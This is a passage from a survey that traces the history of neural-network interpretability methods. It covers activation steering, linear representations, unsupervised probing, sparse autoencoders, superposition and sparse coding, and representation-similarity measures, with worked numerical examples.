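Image researchers borrowed the idea within three years. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) added and subtracted the input vectors from which a generator produces faces. Using one face per concept gave unstable results, but averaging the vectors of three gave consistent pictures. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) used a network that compresses a photograph into a vector and reconstructs the photograph from it. They had 202,599 photographs of faces labeled for 40 attributes, but did not give the network the labels in training. To add glasses to a new face, they took the average vector of faces with glasses, subtracted the average vector of faces without, and added the difference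 to the new face's vector.

They warned that the method has trouble with attributes that often occur together, such as lipstick and heavy make-up. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) added a multiplier α, giving z + αz_smiling, and showed smiles growing broader as α increased. All three papers cite Mikolov's work on word vectors and apply it to images, so they count as "extended".

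### Steering vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did the same inside language models, and their experiments included controlling sentiment and toxicity. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activity from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. The resemblance to the earlier arithmetic is easy to see:

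| Work | Starting vector | What is added |
|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues, 2013 | The word "king" | "Woman" minus "man" |
| Larsen and colleagues, 2015 | The code of a face | Average code with glasses minus average code without |
| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | A language model's activity in one layer | Activity for one prompt minus activity for a contrasting prompt |

*A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) traces steering to a different origin, in language research, starting with the Plug-and-Play Language Model and continuing with steering vectors extracted from a frozen model. The Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to determine how to change the model's activity. Activation addition used a single pair of prompts and needed no labelled data or extra optimisation. Later work replaced the pair with the model's average activity over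 a set of target texts minus its average over all texts. This made the method more like Larsen's and avoided relying on single examples, which had proved unstable for faces.

Language researchers had already changed a model's hidden activity, and image researchers had already obtained directions by subtraction. Turner's group combined the two techniques, so the provisional verdict on its work is "extended".

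Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" in 2023 for much the same methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats it as another name for activation engineering, which is appealing because it usually needs less data than retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its older counterparts are again probes and attribute vectors.

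### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis states the assumption behind all these methods, that a network represents high-level concepts as directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites evidence from language models that includes directions for place and time and one that separates true from false statements across many topics. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal condition, after work by Kiho Park and colleagues. If v is the direction of an attribute m, then for an activation vector ℓ and a positive α,

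Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

For steering to work, moving along the direction must make the attribute more probable. This is a weaker requirement than that of the analogy test, in which the result of the arithmetic must be nearest to one particular word, so Linzen's results don't show that steering fails.

The hypothesis can also refer to different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes how a network represents a feature from how a probe reads it out. Suppose a layer of two units represents "cat" by adding (1, 0) and "happy" by adding (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat produces (1.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy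 one, so it reads "cat" perfectly. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy".

Now suppose a researcher steers towards "cat" by adding the cat probe's weights. The reading for "happy" changes by 1.25 × −0.75 = −0.94, which nearly cancels it. Adding (1, 0) would not have changed it. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore be a poor direction for steering towards it. The difference between two averages, as Larsen used it, recovers (1, 0) if cats and happiness occur independently in the examples. If they tend to occur together, the difference mixes the two concepts, as happened with lipstick and make-up.

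*How Many Features* credits the empirical tradition behind the hypothesis to Mikolov and to Alain and Bengio. The verdict is "extended" because the paper adds a mathematical theory of how many features a layer can hold.

### Probing without labels

Ordinary probes need labels, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model represents a statement as true when people don't know the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the logic of negation. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". A probe gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

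(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Other properties besides truth also reverse between the two statements. The most obvious is whether the statement contains "yes" or "no", and the method removes that difference before training. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. The loss can therefore be low for a direction that tracks something else. Earlier probes had the same problem, but it is harder to notice without labels.

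The method extends probing by changing only the training signal, and its classifier is still a linear probe. *Cluster-norm* cites Alain and Bengio for the linear probe, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also lists their paper among its references.

### Old methods against sparse autoencoders

By 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large set of directions from a layer's activity without labels, had become the best-known way to find concepts in language models. Two groups compared them with simpler methods, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe both studies in *Position*.

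Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and another on the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracted from those activations. They also tested scarce data, noisy labels and classes of very unequal size, where a short list of meaningful features might have helped. The SAE classifier did not outperform the ordinary one in any of these settings.

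AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, tested steering as well as detection. For detection, the researchers generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts and tested whether each method could tell them apart using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression (a linear probe for two classes) and asking a language model. For steering, the model had to answer a request such as "where should I visit today?" while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model judged whether the answer was fluent, was relevant and contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning beat turning up the best-matching SAE feature.

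An older interpretability method performed best at detection. But the methods that Peng and colleagues name as best at steering don't rely on finding a direction, so the steering result doesn't support attribute vectors.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection result by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the deeper layers of ResNet-50 contain no more information than the input pixels, yet probes on those layers do far better than probes on the pixels. An SAE could lose information and still help if it made the relevant part easier to read, but in these tests it evidently didn't do so enough to make up for the loss.

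After these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that both comparisons gave the researcher the concept in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A probe needs examples of "basketball player" before it can find the direction. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts, which a researcher can search for those that predict an outcome. Their examples include which concepts predict how many readers a headline attracts, and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. They also mention newer results in which SAEs do better on known concepts.

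The distinction is sound, and it limits what can be concluded from the 2025 results. But it was drawn after those results were known, and the discoveries cited to support it need comparisons as strict as those for detection and steering. A probe is a poor baseline for discovery because it can't be used to find new concepts. A network's own neurons are a better baseline because, like SAE directions, they provide a ready-made list of candidate concepts. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that MLP neurons can be used to describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE directions.

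## Overlapping codes and sparse dictionaries

A layer with 768 units can hold at most 768 concepts if each concept needs a direction perpendicular to all the others. Language models seem to need far more concepts. Superposition, which Olah and colleagues suspected was the cause of polysemantic units, would make room for them by letting their directions overlap. Connectionists had the idea of overlapping codes more than 30 years before the circuits programme, and they also knew that overlapping concepts interfere with each other.

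### Distributed codes and the superposition catastrophe

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted local codes, where each unit stands for one thing, with distributed codes, where a pattern over many units stands for each thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. One of their examples was coarse coding. Suppose each unit responds when a point on a sheet of paper falls within a broad disc, and each disc overlaps many others. One active unit locates the point only roughly, but all the active units together confine it to the small area their discs share. Broad discs can therefore locate a point more precisely than the same number of small, separate ones. They warned that this works only when few points are present at once, since several nearby points produce an ambiguous pattern.

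The psychologist Simon Thorpe compared local and distributed codes in detail in 1989. The word "distributed" covers two different ideas, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) separate in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a borrowed example of 16 items, made from four shapes and four colours. A local code needs 16 units, one for each item, such as a red triangle. A code that splits each item into independent features needs eight, four for shape and four for colour. A binary code needs only four units, since 2⁴ = 16, and so represents more items than it has units.

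The binary code fails when two items appear together. If a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, the two together produce 0111, which is the pattern for a third item. Psychologists call this the "superposition catastrophe". *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) traces the problem to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986 and shows that even local codes have a version of it. If a network activates the units for a and b, and then those for b and c, all three units are on and the network has no record of which pairs occurred.

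Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy in 1990. To store which word plays which role in a sentence, his method multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, and adds up the resulting tables:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f₁ is a word, r₁ is its role and ⊗ stands for the table of products. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" now give different totals. This method needs many units: if each word is represented by 100 numbers and each role by 10, it takes 1,000. Smolensky also analysed how stored structures interfere when their vectors overlap, and showed that performance declines gradually as more are added.

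Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that interference was already familiar from the associative memories John Hopfield described in 1982. Researchers outside deep learning continued to study how to sum many symbols in one vector. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates how much interference remains between random vectors that are nearly perpendicular, and reports that a recurrent network trained for the same task did no better than the hand-designed schemes.

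In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at the same time, and it developed units that each responded to a single word. These units let the network avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which unselective codes that are adequate for one word at a time become ambiguous when words are combined. The University of Bristol's announcement gave the example of a network with one unit for MONICA and another for JOEY, where activating both causes no confusion.

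Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models* that their work differed from the neuroscience literature they had encountered by treating the chance of features occurring together as a central concept. Bowers's group had made it central eight years earlier, in a psychology journal. The narrow claim that frequent co-occurrence favours dedicated units is therefore provisionally a rediscovery, although Bowers and colleagues did not study how many features a layer can hold.

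### Word senses added together

A standard word vector gives "tie" one set of numbers, whether it means clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(match) + α₃ v(fastening)

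(Sanjeev Arora, the first author, is not the Arora of the 2026 studies of MLP neurons and learned masks.) Under Arora and his coauthors' model of how text arises, each sense's weight equals the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. To test this, they picked random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word, and compared the invented word's vector with the predicted sum. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.91 for one kind of word vector and 0.72 for another. With 30,000 pairs, it was 0.77 and 0.75, respectively.

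The formula does not determine the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v(tie). Arora's group addressed this by considering all words together. The clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". They therefore searched for about 2,000 directions, more than the number of dimensions, such that a few of them account for each word. They called these directions "atoms of discourse". *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) reported that, with up to five atoms per word, the atoms matched English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker could.

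Elhage and colleagues call this the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of. Smolensky had added patterns together in the same units and analysed their interference 26 years earlier. But a designer chooses the vectors in his scheme, whereas word vectors become sums of atoms through training, with more atoms than dimensions. Some recent work has reconnected the two lines. For example, Smolensky's paper is the first entry in the references of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026).

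### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true list of features in a word vector or an image network, so nobody can check directly whether it exceeds the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built networks where they did know. Each input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and tries to restore it:

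h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and the model uses the same directions for writing and reading. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Elhage and colleagues report that, with five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When all features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

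In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so the cosines that determine their interference are 0.31 and −0.81. The table shows the network's output for unit-length directions and no bias.

| Present at full strength | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
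| Features 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 appears alone, ReLU removes the negative interference but leaves two false readings of 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.45, and making the directions about 20 per cent longer to compensate, removes those too and gives exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. However, a lone feature at half strength then reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5, and the trained networks learned a smaller bias.

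No such adjustment helps when features 1 and 3 appear together. Their sum points towards feature 2, so the network outputs mostly feature 2, even though it is absent. With the stronger bias, it outputs only feature 2. This is a small example of the superposition catastrophe, and sparsity matters because it makes the failure rare. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features appear together in about 8 per cent of inputs, compared with 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity.

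Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5 for a feature in the pentagon and 1/2 for one in an opposite pair. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at fractions like these, and the best arrangement switched abruptly as sparsity changed. The researchers suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. They also trained a network with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. It used superposition when the features were sparse enough, which shows that a layer can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

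They wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and presented their contribution as demonstrating it and developing a theory of when it happens. Their work extended Arora's, and others have since extended theirs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but some are still dropped, from full representation, where none are dropped.

The theory also implies that a linear probe's poor performance doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the next layer may recover it with its own nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two on-off features stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature except when both are on. If each is on 5 per cent of the time, ReLU(h) accounts for about 95 per cent of the first feature's variance. The best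 linear reading accounts for 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that respond to pairs of words that mean something different together than apart. No single neuron isolated "social security", but the summed activity of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other observed combination. The paper presents this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. As Shi and colleagues point out, the paper doesn't count features and show that they outnumber neurons, and the three neurons might each detect a finer feature that "social security" combines.

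### Is superposition entanglement renamed?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that work on polysemantic units and superposition repeated an older literature under new names. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that representation learning should aim to "disentangle the factors of variation", a phrase that Elhage and colleagues quote. For a photograph of a face, the factors might be the lighting, the angle and the person's identity. A code is disentangled if each unit tracks one factor, and entangled if factors are mixed across units. In much of the research that followed, researchers trained autoencoders or image generators to produce disentangled codes.

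The critics' complaint about polysemantic units is reasonable. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is entangled in Bengio's sense, and anyone searching for "polysemantic" would have missed the papers on entanglement. The critics also complain that "Zoom In" mentioned disentanglement without citing the literature on it. Black and colleagues note that neuroscientists had another name for this property in cells, "mixed selectivity".

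A unit can be entangled without superposition. For example, if two features are stored along the axes of two units, rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves feature A to (0.71, 0.71) and feature B to (−0.71, 0.71), so each unit responds to both. But the directions are still perpendicular, and the rotation loses no information, just as in the Network Dissection test. Shi and colleagues exclude this case from superposition by requiring that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes two other causes of polysemantic units: nonlinear representations of features and compositional codes that have no separate features.

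With five features in two dimensions, no rotation gives every feature its own unit, so methods that look for better axes within the same space cannot fully disentangle them. The features have to be unpacked into a wider space. Elhage and colleagues add that disentanglement researchers usually assume a few important factors, whereas superposition suits many rare ones that matter only collectively.

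The two fields do share the problem of identification. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the true factors. In the simplest case, two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve. Any rotation of the pair has the same distribution, so no algorithm can tell the original axes from the rotated ones. The theorem shows that for any set of independent, continuously varying factors, some transformation mixes all of them and leaves the distribution unchanged. A method can therefore succeed only by assuming something about the factors or the model. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

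Assuming that features are sparse can make their directions identifiable. If features are usually zero, the activation vectors with one active feature lie along lines from the origin, and those lines reveal the feature directions. Rotating the features would give a different pattern. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a similar result for cases with more features than dimensions. If few features are active at once, the directions are distinct enough and the inputs cover enough combinations, no other equally economical dictionary describes the activity exactly. Any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many entries to describe some inputs.

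The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rule out finding features in superposition, but it shows that success depends on the features being sparse and linear, which is uncertain for real networks. For example, days of the week can form a circle in a language model's activity, which a set of single directions describes poorly. Superposition is more than a new name for entanglement, and the verdict on it is "extended", because Elhage and colleagues credit the older work and add the case in which features outnumber dimensions.

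### Sparse coding and the single-pass encoder

The method for separating overlapping codes came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns in which a few, added together, could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph. They obtained short edges at particular angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Their 1997 paper studied dictionaries with more entries than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse code for an image, whereas interpretability research, as Elhage and colleagues observe, looks for a sparse code behind the activity of neurons.

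In the form now common in interpretability, sparse coding finds the coefficients a for an activation vector x by minimising

½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ,  with every aⱼ ≥ 0

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, each of length 1. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using the entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Olshausen and Field also allowed negative coefficients and tried several penalties. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for each input while D is fixed and adjusting D to reduce the error while the coefficients are fixed.

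A standard way to find the coefficients is to start from zero and repeat

a ← max(0, a + η[Dᵀ(x − Da) − λ])

where η is the step size. The term x − Da is the part of the input that the current coefficients leave unexplained. An entry grows only if it helps to explain that remainder, so entries compete with each other.

An SAE keeps the dictionary and replaces the repeated steps with one:

a = ReLU(Ex + c)

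Training adjusts the encoder weights E and the biases c along with the dictionary. Using an encoder takes much less computation when there are millions of activation vectors, but it must compute each entry without information about what the other entries already account for.

The unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, 0.87), at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, illustrate the difference. If the input is exactly d₁, the correct code uses only the first entry. An encoder whose weights are the dictionary vectors themselves computes the products 1, 0.5 and −0.5. With a bias of −0.1, it outputs 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The second entry is wrongly active, and the reconstruction is (1.10, 0.35), with a squared error of 0.13.

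Per-sample optimisation with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5 makes the same error at first and then corrects it. The third coefficient stays at zero throughout.

| Step | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0 |

As the first coefficient grows, it accounts for more of the input, and too little remains to make the second nonzero. The coefficients settle at 0.9, 0 and 0, with a squared error of 0.01. The error remains because the penalty keeps the first coefficient at 0.9 instead of 1.

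A trained encoder can use weights other than the dictionary vectors, but no choice of weights fully solves the problem. In this dictionary d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so for any weight vector w, w·d₂ = w·d₁ + w·d₃. If the encoder responds to d₂ with 1, it must respond to d₁ or d₃ with at least 0.5. A bias strong enough to silence that false response also silences d₂ at half strength or less. The same equation limits sparse coding. If d₁ and d₃ are both present, their sum equals d₂, and the penalty wrongly favours d₂ because that explanation uses one entry instead of two.

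In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much error the encoder introduces. They generated vectors of 768 numbers from known dictionaries, trained SAEs on them, and then recomputed the coefficients by optimisation while keeping each learned dictionary fixed. With 3,072 dictionary entries, a standard SAE's coefficients had a correlation of 0.833 with the true ones, and recomputing them raised this to 0.975. With about 12,000 entries, the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, and recomputing raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

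### Sparse word vectors as precedents

Language researchers applied these methods to word vectors well before anyone applied them to the hidden layers of large language models. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn ordinary word vectors into much longer ones made up mostly of zeros. They used a word-intrusion test to check whether the new dimensions meant anything. In this test, a person sees the top words for one dimension plus an unrelated word and tries to pick out the unrelated one. People did better with the sparse vectors than with the original ones. Arora and colleagues credit this work as an inspiration for theirs.

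In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, an autoencoder with a sparse hidden layer trained on existing word vectors, and used the same kind of test. It was a sparse autoencoder in today's sense, with a single-pass encoder and a wide hidden layer that people could interpret. The architecture predates SPINE. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, cite sparse autoencoders from 2006, and in 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network of fixed depth to imitate the repeated steps of sparse coding.

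*Toy Models* called sparse coding the most natural mathematical formulation of the search for features in superposition, and acknowledged earlier work that used it this way. Lee Sharkey and colleagues soon used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract known features from toy data. In 2023 two groups applied SAEs to small transformers and found dictionary entries for DNA sequences and legal language, and larger versions followed for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Those groups credited earlier dictionary learning. Their work was new in decomposing a hidden layer's activity, which changes with the context, rather than word vectors, which stay the same wherever the word appears. The verdict is therefore "extended", though readable dictionary entries were not a new kind of result in 2023.

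### Known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activity, how easily people or other models can describe its entries, and how useful those entries are in further tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good scores mean that an SAE has found the right features.

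They first generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In a long-tailed version, which they consider more realistic, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest in about three per million. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

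This test may be close to the limit of what is possible. *Toy Models* discusses a result from compressed sensing that recovering k active features out of n takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). Here that expression is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions available. But when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the information was there. Another type of dictionary explained 67 per cent of the variance in the same data but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, so reconstruction alone is a poor guide to whether a dictionary is correct.

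Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions, using activity from two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version kept the dictionary at its random starting values, one kept the encoder weights at theirs, and one let each dictionary entry move only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These comparisons resemble the randomisation tests for saliency maps. If a score measures what an SAE learned in training, it should fall sharply when training can't change the relevant part.

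| Test | Partly random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding named concepts with few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores fell very little, so a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. That doesn't mean trained SAEs learn nothing. The version with restricted movement is less random than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 lets an entry turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises its similarity to the feature from near 0 to about 0.6. This objection doesn't apply to the versions with a completely frozen part, but those still train their other half, so a high score may reflect what that half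 has learned.

SAEs look better when compared with other methods that produce a list of concepts without labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the activity of a vision network and checked whether its entries matched objects that people had outlined in a separate set of photographs. At least one SAE entry passed a set level of accuracy for 26.4 per cent of the object classes, compared with 7.9 per cent for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, and 2.6 per cent for clustering. Clustering did better on one measure, the share of a concept's strongest examples that belonged to the same class. The SAE had many more chances to match than PCA, because it had 16,384 entries and PCA had at most 1,024. The comparison with clustering is fairer,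 because it used 16,384 clusters.

### Features as topics

Girrbach and Akata, who first posted their paper in 2025, suggest that some of the disappointment with SAEs comes from expecting the wrong thing of them. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a 2003 method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. In their version, a document's vector is the sum of many small contributions along topic directions, plus random noise. They then ask which topic strengths are most probable given the vector. Under certain assumptions about the strengths, the answer minimises

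‖x − Da‖² / 2σ² + β Σⱼ aⱼ

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how strongly the model expects small strengths. This is the sparse coding objective again, with different constants. Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are themes that combine to describe a text or image, and that they may be badly suited to steering a model one feature at a time. In practice, they merged an SAE's entries into broader topics, which were more coherent than those from strong existing methods. They used them to trace changing themes in Japanese woodblock prints.

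The reading has precedents in Arora's atoms of discourse, which were already topics, each describing which words tend to occur together, and in Olshausen and Field's 1997 probabilistic derivation of sparse coding. Girrbach and Akata cite Olshausen and Field's earlier paper and add the link to topic models, so the verdict is "extended". Their conclusion about steering is weaker than the derivation, because many different accounts of where the data come from lead to the same objective, including one in which the network uses each direction in its computation. The mathematics shows that a topic model can explain why SAEs work, but experiments have to settle whether a given feature can steer a network.

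### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE's dictionary reflects the network's own features, training it again from a different random seed should give much the same dictionary. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that it often doesn't, even with the same data and settings. Locatello and colleagues had reported a similar dependence on the seed in 2019, for autoencoders meant to disentangle a few factors. Their result gave good reason to run the later test, but the two studies measured different things, so the later one doesn't count as a rediscovery.

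Choi and colleagues blame part of the problem on the encoder. During training, an SAE updates its dictionary using the encoder's coefficients, so errors like the false 0.4 in the example also affect the dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, returns to sparse coding and optimises the coefficients for each input throughout training. It then recalculates the active coefficients without the penalty, which would turn the 0.9 in the example into 1. It also discourages entries that are active together from becoming too similar. Earlier in 2026, a group that removed the encoder without making these additions reported worse recovery for larger dictionaries.

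On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including long-tailed ones where SAEs did badly. On four sets of activations from vision and language networks, its agreement between runs was 17.6 per cent higher for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent higher for coefficients than the average of six SAE types. The verdict is "continued", because the paper explicitly returns to the alternating procedure of the 1990s.

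Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for a correct dictionary. PCA, for example, gives the same directions every time but can't find more features than there are dimensions. In the artificial data, agreement correlated with accuracy, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. But those data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, and real activity may not have that structure.

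Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that the instability has been overstated. Their theory predicts that a small SAE finds the most common features and that a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger one. When two SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of their features matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, apparently because they had split into narrower ones, but some of these came back in still larger dictionaries.

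Both these results and the artificial tests of Korznikov and colleagues show that common features are the easiest to recover. According to the theory, a large enough dictionary will also recover rare features if training uses the right sparsity and comes close to the best possible solution. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct size and sparsity, but most still missed the rare features, so ordinary training may not come close enough to that solution.

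## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

The universality claim in "Zoom In" is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. SAEs trained on the same activity can learn different dictionaries, though, so networks trained separately might have even less in common. Researchers had been testing versions of the universality claim since the 1990s, and to do so they needed a way to compare two networks.

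Comparing unit 7 of one network with unit 7 of another doesn't work because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. The 96 channels in AlexNet's first layer can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁰ orders, and the order that training produces depends on the random starting weights.

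Suppose three networks each have a layer of two units. The table gives their activation vectors for four photographs, with each unit's average subtracted.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Dog | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Lorry | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Network B has the same units as A in the opposite order. If we match units by number, the correlation between A and B is zero, although they differ only in numbering. Network C has the same units as A in the same order, but the unit that separates animals from vehicles is half as active and the other unit is twice as active. As a result, the cat is closest to the dog in A but to the car in C. Researchers have disagreed about whether such distances matter, and therefore about whether A and C are alike.

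### Correlating distances

The first of these measures came out of a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of an internal state depends on its distance from other states in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody could tell whether two such spaces were the same, since networks can have different numbers of units and different weights. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the axes don't have to match. They computed the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in one network, did the same in the other, and correlated the two lists. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the correlation unchanged. In the example, it is 1 for A and B and −0.16 for A and C.

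They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. They encoded the samples in four ways, likening the encodings to the different sense organs of different species. Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding from different starting weights were above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on three of the different encodings were also above 0.8, but two of those encodings were almost perfectly correlated to begin with, so this agreement is weak evidence.

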